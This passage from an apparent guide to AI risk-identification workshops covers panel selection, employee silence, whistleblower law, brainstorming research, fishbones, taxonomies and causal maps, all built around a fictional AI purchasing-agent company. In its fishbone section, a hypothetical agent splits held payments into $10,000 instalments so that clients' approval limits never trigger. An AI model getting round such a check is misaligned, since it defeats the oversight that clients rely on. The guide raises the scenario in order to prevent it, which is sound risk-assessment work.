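Two people for each of the eight rows in the coverage table would make a panel of 16. In a two-hour meeting, each person would have seven and a half minutes to speak, compared with 24 minutes on a panel of five. Larger panels work better when people contribute in writing, and hundreds can take part that way, as in the study with 272 experts. A company that can hold only one meeting might do better to choose one person per row and interview a few others beforehand.

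### Volunteers and conflicts of interest

Asking for volunteers is easy, but volunteers may differ from the employees who don't come forward. Suppose a company has 200 employees, 60 of whom are worried about the release. If 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others volunteer, the company gets 12 worried volunteers and 7 unworried ones. Worried employees would then make up 63% of the volunteers but 30% of the staff.

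If volunteers are disproportionately people who worry about a product, this may do little harm to a list of risks, since such people have often noticed something. It would distort an estimate of how likely each risk is. The opposite bias is also possible, because the engineers who know most about an imminent release are often too busy to volunteer. Inviting people by role, and drawing lots where several hold the same role, avoids most of both biases.

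Nearly every insider has a conflict of interest. A product manager's bonus may depend on the release date, and employees who own shares gain if the product sells. The sums can be large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Outsiders have interests too. A security consultant who sells audits profits when people are alarmed, and an economist may advise a competitor.

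If a company excluded everyone with a stake in a product's release, it would lose most of the people who understand the product. It can instead ask panel members to declare their interests and let those with a stake help list risks, since they can still identify real ones. Their interests matter more when the panel estimates how likely each risk is, so the facilitator can calculate the results with and without them and report both. The people who gain most from the release should not decide whether a risk is acceptable.

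### Outsiders and confidential information

An outsider usually needs less secret information than the company fears. To judge whether agents could cause a shortage, the economist needs to know the number of clients, each agent's spending limit and how often the agents check prices, but she does not need the code. The company can put these facts in a short written brief and let outsiders request anything missing. An employee who is not working on the release should check the brief, because the writer's choice of what to include affects what the outsiders will overlook.

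Safety justifies some secrecy. Koessler and Schuett note that certain diagrams of a company's safeguards would help malicious actors and need strong protection. Outsiders can read such material at the company's office without taking copies.

A confidentiality agreement for the panel should cover specific secrets, end on a stated date and allow reports to public authorities. Sayidali and colleagues describe an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broader confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. An outsider who signs a similar agreement may learn of a danger and be unable to tell anyone who could act on it.

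### Rank and the Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the disaster and added an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose one.

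In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write on slips of paper the probability that a main engine failure would prevent a shuttle flight from being completed. Two engineers gave answers that amounted to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, the manager put the chance of success at 100%, then subtracted a tiny amount, which turned out to be 1 in 100,000.

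The shuttle's later record fits the engineers' figures much better. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or one in 68. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000 it would have been about one in a million.

The shuttle case shows that people in one organisation can hold risk estimates a thousandfold apart, and that a panel of only managers would have missed the disagreement. The engineers worked on the machinery, while the managers also had to justify the programme, so differences in knowledge or incentives, rather than rank, may have caused the gap. NASA officials argued that success had to be almost certain because the shuttle carried people, which treats the safety requirement as evidence that the shuttle met it. Engineers also disagreed among themselves. According to Feynman's appendix, engineers at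 the engine's manufacturer put its risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, did speak up, warning NASA that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. The company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, at first recommended against launching. He changed his mind after NASA managers objected and a more senior Thiokol executive told him to put on his management hat. Because Lund had the same training and data throughout, his reversal is better evidence that position affects judgement than the gap between the estimates is.

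In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the seals over several years, because shuttles kept returning safely. Separating the ranks would have revealed Lund's change of mind, but it would have helped less with an error that both ranks shared.

### How often employees stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Many feared that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. The 85% figure is weak evidence of how often employees keep quiet about danger, because it includes people who recalled only one occasion in their whole career and covers concerns about all kinds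 of workplace problems.

For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline. Crew members reported staying silent in about half of the situations where they thought safety required them to speak up. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and a feeling that speaking up would be useless.

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Mark Noort, Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that someone had voiced a safety concern in all but two. This is compatible with the previous result, because a transcript counts if one crew member speaks up once, even if everyone else stays quiet. Accidents are also poor evidence about silence in general, since the danger is often obvious by the end. But the transcripts do show that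 speaking up was not enough, and the researchers concluded that crews also needed to get better at listening.

Experiments can isolate the effect of authority more directly, though they usually measure obedience. Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown man telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one prepared to give it before an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a familiar drug, a doctor whose name the nurses knew and freedom to consult colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were willing to give the overdose. Because several conditions changed at once, the difference cannot be attributed to the freedom to consult alone, but it suggests that obedience depends heavily on circumstances a facilitator can alter.

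Asking employees whether they would raise a concern doesn't reliably show whether they will. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that personal traits, working conditions and the type of wrongdoing were better predictors of people's stated intention to report than of actual reporting. The same doubt applies when an AI company surveys its own staff, as some now do for the reports that accompany new models. Most of this research comes from hospitals and airlines, where everyone can recognise an overdose or a crash. An AI employee often has to raise a concern about something that has never happened, which makes it easier for colleagues to dismiss.

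### Remedies and what they cost

Anonymity removes some of the fear of speaking openly, but on a small panel the content of an answer can identify its author. If only the product manager attended the meeting about the approval step, other members can tell that she wrote an unsigned note about it. The facilitator can rewrite answers in neutral language, and can include what the note reports in the brief if another source confirms it. Anonymity also makes answers harder to judge. A claim about attackers deserves more attention when it comes from the security engineer, so the facilitator might attribute it to "a member with security experience" if at least two members fit that description.

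In meetings, junior members can speak before senior ones. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 AD, has judges do this in capital cases. Speaking first keeps juniors from echoing the boss, but it exposes them, because they have to commit to a view before they know what she thinks. The first speaker may also sway everyone who follows, whatever their rank. Feynman's slips of paper avoid both problems if people write before anyone talks and the facilitator reads the answers out, which takes a few minutes.

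Besides the order of speaking, a senior person's behaviour matters. In three studies, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2013) found that leaders who felt more powerful talked more, and that their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. In Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson's (2006) survey of 23 intensive care units for newborns, staff in lower-status professions felt less safe speaking up, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated contributions. That link with leaders' behaviour is a correlation, and units with confident nurses may simply have friendlier doctors. A company could also keep managers out of the session, but it would then lose what they know about rivals and deadlines.

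An outside facilitator does not report to anyone in the room or depend on the company for promotion. She will probably know less about the product, though, and may miss the significance of a remark that an insider would pursue. She also costs money, and if she hopes for another contract, she has a reason to please whoever hired her. The company can reduce that pressure by having the board appoint her, with a fee that does not depend on the findings.

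None of these measures helps if people expect managers to ignore what they say. Koessler and Schuett point out that carrying out an assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results, and they call for structures that tie the results to decisions. One simple version requires a named manager to explain in writing what the company will do about each item on the panel's list. With a long list, this takes considerable time, and managers may start to give stock answers instead of reasons.

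Employees also need a way to report dangers after the panel finishes its work. One model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports from pilots and others since 1976 and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report in time. Such a system is easier to trust when an independent body receives the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a danger occurs.

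Employees who report wrongdoing outside their company can seriously damage their careers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who revealed a fraud, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees who stayed anonymous may have fared better. The risk to AI workers depends partly on how much the law protects them.

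### Legal protection in the United States

By late 2026 Congress had not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but the laws for private companies generally protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception. An employee who believes a model is dangerous may therefore have no protection if releasing it would be legal.

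Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would bar employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Violations include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill offers no rewards for reporting. Legal 500 lists independent contractors among the people it covers, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that protection to a later version.

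Senator Chuck Grassley's office says in *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from making disclosures to the government. Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible committee in support of the bill, which was introduced in May 2025 but was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

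In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not settled the bill by mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that a senator expected it to be resolved together with defence spending. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI safety laws but says that divided government makes the timing uncertain.

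California has gone further than Congress, but its SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger could reach a catastrophic threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law applies to developers of the largest models and covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented company's product manager might not qualify. A seat on the risk panel could strengthen her claim, though a court might disagree.

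New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Other states may find it harder to add whistleblower protections. A Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue failed in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

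Even under a good statute, retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak can tell which account is right.

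### Legal protection in the European Union

European law puts more of the burden of proof on the employer. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. As the German trade article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* explains, a company that dismisses, transfers or cuts the pay of someone who has made a report must show that the report was not the reason. The directive protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. It does not protect someone who hacks into a system to collect evidence.

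The European Commission launched its own reporting tools as enforcement of the AI Act began. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use a secure inbox at the Commission's AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). This solves a common problem with anonymous reports, that nobody can ask the sender for details. A separate complaints tool is open to the public, but its users must identify themselves.

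The directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but has no general provision for other dangers an AI worker might see. The AI Act's duties therefore determine much of what a worker can safely report. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. Until then, someone who reports that such a system lacks the safeguards those rules will require may not be reporting a breach.

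In the running case, the security engineer's warning about hijacked agents could concern a breach if the company also provides the underlying model and that model falls under the strictest rules. The economist's warning about medicine shortages probably would not, since agents that all buy the same medicine may break no rule. She is also less protected if she advises the panel informally, because the directive's employment protections do not automatically cover independent researchers with no contractual tie to a company. A written contract with each outside member would clarify their status.

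## Drawing up the list of risks in a group

Once the company has recruited its panel, the facilitator can ask the six members what could go wrong. The systems administrator from the trial client has joined the original five. The panel would probably come up with more risks if everyone first spent a quarter of an hour writing in silence than if they started by calling out ideas round a table, as many facilitators would have them do.

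### The workshop

1. The facilitator briefs the group. Everyone gets the same short description of the agent, the threshold for a catastrophe and the period to consider, such as the two years after release.
2. Each member writes alone for 15 minutes, putting one risk on each card. A card should name the harm and say how it would come about.
3. Members share their cards in turn. Each reads out one, the facilitator copies it onto a board, and the next member follows. Anyone may pass and rejoin later, and nobody comments yet.
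4. The group clarifies each item. Members may ask what the words mean or how one event leads to the next, but they leave arguments about likelihood for another day.
5. The group merges duplicates. Two cards are duplicates only if they share a cause as well as a harm. Unwanted orders after a faulty update and unwanted orders after a hijacking stay separate, because the company would prevent them in different ways.
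6. The facilitator keeps every remaining item, including those that only one member raised, and notes how many members wrote each one.

If rank might keep anyone quiet, the facilitator can read the cards out, as with Feynman's slips of paper.

This is a version of the nominal group technique, which the management researchers Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described in *A Group Process Model for Problem Identification and Program Planning* (1971). It is called "nominal" because the members are a group in name only during the silent stage. The original technique ends with a vote: members privately rank the most important items, and the facilitator adds up the ranks. A panel that is still identifying risks should postpone the vote.

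Taking turns also helps with the problem of hidden profiles, since each member has to state what they know before the conversation settles on what everyone knows. In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared 60 groups and found that those using their technique produced more ideas than those that only discussed the problem. They may not have been neutral, since they were testing their own technique, but other psychologists' experiments on brainstorming support the silent stage.

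The counts from step 6 give a rough idea of how much the panel has missed. Suppose the members write 54 cards and merge them into 38 risks, of which 27 came from one member, seven from two, three from three and one from four. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula for estimating how many species a wildlife survey has overlooked. It uses the number of species found in exactly one sample (Q₁) and in exactly two (Q₂), out of k samples:

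missed species ≈ (k − 1)/k × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

If each member counts as one sample, the estimate is 5/6 × 27²/14, or about 43 risks that nobody wrote down. This could be much too high for a mixed panel, because specialists' lists overlap little even when each specialist has covered their own field well. Still, a facilitator who sees so little overlap has a good reason to hold another round.

### Why people think of more when they write alone

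Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on one another's suggestions and avoid criticism. Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim in 1958 by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked separately and removing duplicates. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups of four produced. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such comparisons. People working separately did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

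(Psychologists call the pooled individuals a "nominal group" too, although they never meet. The comparisons therefore bear on the silent writing and say little about the rest of Delbecq and Van de Ven's technique.)

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups did worse. People might make less effort when their ideas go into a common pool, or they might hold back for fear of what others will think. Groups might also suffer from production blocking, where members have to wait because only one person can speak at a time.

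The first experiment tested coasting. Schoolboys in Tübingen spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. The researchers told some of them that each boy's ideas would be assessed individually. This raised the output of real groups from 24 ideas to 32, but also that of pooled individuals from 65 to 84. The average quality of the ideas hardly differed, so the pooled individuals also had more good ideas, about 13 with individual assessment, compared with three for the real groups.

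Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas. In the second experiment, students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic when they expected no evaluation and about 26 when they believed that judges or classmates would evaluate them. If groups already suffered from this fear, adding it in the third experiment should have narrowed the gap between groups and individuals. The gap did not narrow significantly, but the sample was small enough to have hidden a modest effect.

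In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms and asked them how Germany could reduce unemployment. Lights showed when another member of their group of four was talking. Some students had to wait until the lights went out before they spoke, while others could ignore the lights.

| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together, as an ordinary group | 55.7 |
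| Apart, waiting for the lights and hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Apart, waiting for the lights and hearing nobody | 45.7 |
| Apart, ignoring the lights | 102.7 |
| Apart, as ordinary individuals | 106.0 |

Having to wait to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, even for students who could not hear anyone else. A lack of time does not explain this, because the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one. Each row of the table averages only three groups, but the difference is large. A later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, also identifies blocking as the major cause.

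*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), a meta-analysis, confirmed that brainstorming groups generally produce fewer and worse ideas than individuals who work alone and then pool their ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. The effect of the experimenter's presence suggests that self-consciousness plays some part. But the studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that changes only whether people have to wait their turn to speak.

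The students all knew much the same about unemployment, so these results don't show how many extra risks a panel of specialists would find by writing first. Diehl and Stroebe describe two other experiments that are closer to a mixed panel. In one, groups produced the fewest ideas when every member believed all the others were experienced at the task. In the other, people produced more when they thought each member was working on a different problem. A facilitator could use both results in the briefing by telling each member which part of the subject the panel relies on them to cover.

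### Working forward from driving forces

People given a blank card tend to write down worries they already had. Prompts can direct their attention to other risks, and members should answer each prompt on paper before discussing it. Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques, because some trace causes forward to harms and others trace harms back to causes.

In scenario analysis, the panel reasons forward. It first chooses an issue and a period, then lists the driving forces, meaning the events and trends most likely to shape what happens. It combines these into several possible futures and writes a short story of how each could unfold. Finally, members take each future in turn and ask what risks it would create or make worse.

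With two possible outcomes for each force, three forces give eight futures and five give 32, so panels often pick the two most important forces and draw a two-by-two matrix. For the invented company, the two forces might be how many firms sell purchasing agents in two years and whether governments require a person to approve large purchases.

| | Governments require approval | Governments leave it to clients |
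|---|---|---|
| **One seller dominates** | Clerks approve hundreds of orders a day without reading them. When the seller's servers fail, thousands of firms cannot buy anything. | A faulty update reaches nearly every client within an hour. |
| **Many sellers compete** | Sellers attract clients with an "approve all" button. | Sellers drop one safeguard after another, and their agents outbid each other for scarce supplies. |

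The top left cell contains two risks that nobody on the panel had named. The product manager had thought of approval as a safeguard the company might remove, but had not considered that people might stop reading what they approve. The matrix also provides warning signs. If the company sees clients approving orders within a second of receiving them, it knows part of one scenario has begun.

Koessler and Schuett point out that there is little evidence that the scenarios people develop this way come true, so a company should not treat them as predictions. The method also gives no guidance on which forces to choose. A panel of engineers might have picked the agent's accuracy and its speed, and would probably have missed both risks in the top left cell.

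### Working backward from a harm

The fishbone method starts with the harm, which the facilitator writes at the right of a board as the head of a fish. The facilitator then draws a spine leading to the head and adds a bone for each category of cause. The panel adds causes to each bone, asks how each one might occur, and keeps asking until the answers stop being useful. Members then check the diagram for gaps and discuss which causes matter most. Manufacturers, who first used the method to control product quality, often choose categories such as machinery, people and money. The invented company uses technical, economic, political and organisational bones, and the head is "the agent causes large losses at many clients at once".

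| Bone | Cause | How might that occur? | And how might that occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Every agent makes the same mistake on the same day. | An update changes how agents read prices in foreign currencies. | The company tests updates only on invoices in dollars. |
| Economic | Agents pay several times the normal price. | They all order after the same news report, and sellers' software raises prices as demand grows. | Most clients keep the buying rules that came with the product. |
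| Political | Banks freeze clients' accounts. | Agents keep paying suppliers after a government has put them under sanctions. | The agents' list of banned suppliers updates once a week. |
| Organisational | Nobody stops the agents for a whole weekend. | The engineer on duty needs a manager's permission. | Managers fear breaking contracts that promise uninterrupted service. |

The last row is partly guesswork, because nobody on the panel has ever had to stop all the agents. The facilitator marks it as a question for the engineer who handles emergencies.

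The group finds another cause only when the facilitator puts two members' cards side by side. The systems administrator has written that her firm's accounting software holds any payment above $10,000 until someone checks it, and that a colleague might raise this limit by mistake. The machine-learning researcher has written that the agent could run up large computing bills. Training rewarded it for finishing tasks, so when a big step fails, it breaks the step into smaller ones and tries again. The agent could therefore split a held payment into several below $10,000, which the software would let through unchecked.

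The agent would treat a held payment as a failed step, so it could pay an invoice for $200,000 in 20 instalments of $10,000, none of which the software would hold. If criminals sent fake invoices to thousands of clients, the same model would try to get round each client's limit, and the money could be gone before anyone checked a payment. The administrator and the researcher had each written down a minor risk, because the administrator did not know that the agent tended to split tasks and the researcher did not know about the limit.

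This cause does not fit neatly on any one bone because, as Koessler and Schuett note, a fishbone shows straight chains of causes and cannot show feedback loops or causes that strengthen one another. Causal maps can show both. A panel that leaves out a category will also probably miss the causes in it, and people who have thought about a problem for years may come up with nothing new when asked "why?". But the method is quick and easy to explain, so a company loses little by trying it. The company can also draw a second fishbone whose bones are the stages of development, from training to monitoring after release.

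### Checking the list against a taxonomy

A panel can look for risks it has missed by going through a taxonomy, which sorts known risks into categories. The largest collection for this purpose is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, anyone can copy the database, and each entry includes the passage it is taken from. The questions below show how the invented company's facilitator might use the domains.

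| Domain | Subdomains | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Could agents at many firms shut the same small suppliers out of the market? |
| Privacy and security | 2 | What could an attacker read after taking over one agent? |
| Misinformation | 2 | What would agents buy after a false report of a shortage? |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Could a client use the agent to order materials for a weapon? |
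| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Would clients' staff still know how to buy supplies if the agents stopped? |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Which safeguards would the company drop to keep up with a rival? |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | What might two firms' agents do when they negotiate with each other? |

The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they occur before or after release. These three distinctions give eight combinations that a panel can go through in turn. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in an earlier edition with 1,612 risks, 62% arose after release and only 13% before it. A panel that has also concentrated on the released product could ask what the agent might do during the company's tests.

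One framework is not enough, because none of the 65 documents in the same edition covered all 24 subdomains. The most comprehensive covered 19, and the average was eight. The number of entries under a heading also does not indicate its importance. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, accounted for about 1% of the risks, but the 272 experts in the Delphi study mentioned earlier rated it among the five most severe (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

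Combining categories from two classifications can reveal risks that neither contains. Koessler and Schuett use the example of a scheme by Avin and colleagues (2018), which sorts global catastrophes by the system they damage, how they spread and why prevention fails, and mentions AI only as a weapon. By combining damage to food supplies with people's tendency to trust machines too much, Koessler and Schuett identified the risk that food supply chains come to depend entirely on AI systems and then break down.

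Taxonomies take a long time to build, and even the largest has gaps. Slattery and colleagues could not assign 13% of their entries to a domain, because the descriptions lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. They note that existing frameworks seldom explain how human decisions and the behaviour of AI systems combine to cause harm, so a search of the database might not have found the split invoice. Since they drew only on published frameworks, any risk that every previous writer overlooked will be missing from the database.

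The panel should draw up its own list of risks before seeing the taxonomy, so that members can use the 24 headings to find gaps in the list. Members who start with the headings are likely to write something under each and then stop.

### Role-play

In a role-play, people make decisions themselves against opponents who respond, whereas with scenarios and fishbones they describe what others would do. The best-documented example for AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers added a fixed structure the following year. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early description of the game, presents it as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical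 decisions and educate players.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually raced one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams stole one another's models and research in nearly every game. Governments reacted slowly, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, and deception was common even after teams had signed agreements.

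These lessons come from the three lead facilitators' recollections, which an independent specialist collected. An evaluation based on the players was still forthcoming when the paper was published, so the paper does not establish what players learned. The facilitators said that running the games had made them more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. However, the designers built the game around a race and intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is hard to tell whether the races and the facilitators' worry reflect real-world conditions or the game's design.

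There is better evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green described six real conflicts to people who did not know the outcomes. Role-players predicted correctly 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. The participants were forecasting the decisions of parties whose interests Green had described to them, and he did not test whether role-play uncovers risks that nobody has thought of.

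A company can try a small version of such a game in an afternoon. In the running case, the political scientist plays a minister who has found the agents inside a government network, the security engineer plays the criminals, and the product manager plays the company. The minister gives the company six hours to say which clients' agents are involved. The product manager then realises that the records are on the clients' computers and nobody at the company can read them without permission. The facilitator adds this problem to the list, whether or not the rest of the game was realistic.

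### Signs that the exercise has gone wrong

A long list can still be poor. If it has one or two items under each heading of a taxonomy, in much the same words as the taxonomy, the members have probably just filled in the headings. The facilitator can check by comparing the list with the cards from the silent round. Items that are on no card and mention nothing specific to the product probably came from the taxonomy. It would be better to take a heading and ask the member who knows most about it for an example from their own work.

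Sorting the items by the four bones of the fishbone may also show that most of them come from one field. If 30 of 38 risks are technical, the engineers probably outnumbered everyone else or the briefing described only the software, though the product may in fact have mostly technical risks. The facilitator can check who wrote the other eight. If the economist and the political scientist handed in nearly empty cards, they may not have understood what the agent does, and a demonstration would help more than another prompt.

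Vague items such as "loss of control" and "over-reliance" are hard to spot because they sound serious and everyone agrees with them. The company cannot work out from them what to change, and two members may mean different things by them. Each item needs a mechanism, meaning who or what acts, which safeguard fails and who suffers. "Over-reliance" might become "hospitals replace their buyers with AI agents, the agents stop during a software failure, and no one left knows which supplier has the cancer drug". If nobody can supply a mechanism, the facilitator should keep the item but mark it as unexplained, because the member who raised it may have noticed something they cannot yet describe.

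## Mapping how technical, economic and political events affect one another

A list of risks doesn't show how the events on it affect one another. The invented company's list might have separate lines for a rival launching first, the company cutting its safety checks short and a government restricting AI agents. But a rival's launch would give the company a reason to shorten its checks, shorter checks would make a serious incident more likely, and an incident could lead to rules that change how all the sellers compete.

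Large engineering projects have the same problem. Companies usually record a project's risks in a register. Ackermann, Eden and colleagues point out in *Systemic risk assessment* that these registers do not account for one risk making another worse, or for several risks together doing more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They studied a multinational organisation that had run far over budget on several projects.

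### Drawing a causal map

The simplest remedy is a causal map, which a group can draw with sticky notes on a whiteboard or with special software. Koessler and Schuett give four steps:

1. The group brainstorms events connected with an issue. A panel that already has a list of risks can start from that.
2. It puts related events into clusters, such as events that involve suppliers or customers.
3. It draws arrows between the events. An arrow from A to B means that A may lead to B.
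4. It looks over the whole map for central events, clusters and loops, in which a chain of arrows returns to the event where it began.

A plus or minus sign on each arrow makes the loops easier to understand. A plus means the first event makes the second more likely, and a minus means less likely. Part of the invented company's map has six arrows.

| From | To | Sign | Drawn by |
|---|---|---|---|
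| The rival brings its launch forward | The company shortens its checks | + | Product manager |
| The company shortens its checks | The rival brings its launch forward | + | Economist |
| The company shortens its checks | An agent causes a serious incident | + | Security engineer |
| An agent causes a serious incident | Governments adopt strict rules | + | Political scientist |
| Governments adopt strict rules | The company shortens its checks | − | Political scientist |
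| Governments adopt strict rules | The rival brings its launch forward | + | Economist |

These arrows form three loops. A loop with an odd number of minus signs dampens a change, and one with an even number, including none, amplifies it. In the first loop, the company and its rival can each respond to the other's earlier launch date, so each earlier date can prompt another. In the second, shorter checks can lead to an incident, then to strict rules and longer checks, which reduces the danger. The third includes the economist's arrow from strict rules to an earlier launch, drawn because sellers may hurry to release their agents before the rules take effect. In this loop, an incident leads to strict rules, and the rush to launch before them leads to shorter checks and another incident.

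A strict law could therefore make the agents more dangerous for a year and safer afterwards. The political scientist knew that governments often announce rules long before they apply, and the economist knew how firms tend to use the delay. Neither had written this effect on a card, because it depends on both facts. Four of the six arrows begin or end at "the company shortens its checks", so it is the most central event on this part of the map. It is also the only one of the four events that the company itself decides.

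Koessler and Schuett think causal mapping may be especially helpful for exploring competition between AI companies, because it involves so many interactions. They also reproduce another researcher's map of the loops in AI regulation. In one loop, ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation, which could make a stronger law less likely.

Each arrow on the map shows someone's belief that one event would cause another, but the map doesn't show which beliefs are wrong. The facilitator should ask whoever draws an arrow how the first event would cause the second, and write the answer beside it. Most versions of the map also don't include probabilities.

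### What groups have learned from causal maps

In *Systemic risk elicitation* (2014), Ackermann, Howick and colleagues described how to use causal maps to learn about the risks of complicated projects from the people involved. *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (2012) reported an earlier trial of the approach by the same five researchers in Shetland, a group of islands north of Scotland with no cable to the mainland's electricity grid. An energy company there wanted to use more renewable power without risking blackouts, and had invited academics to help. The researchers ran three workshops of eight to 16 people, each lasting four to five hours. The first was for the project team, the second for islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, and the third for the energy company's technical staff.

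Participants worked in pairs at laptops, where they typed in risks that appeared anonymously on a shared screen and then linked them with arrows. The facilitator picked out the risks with many links in both directions, and the pairs rated each one's possible impact from 0 to 100. They also judged which were most likely in the next six months and which in the longer term.

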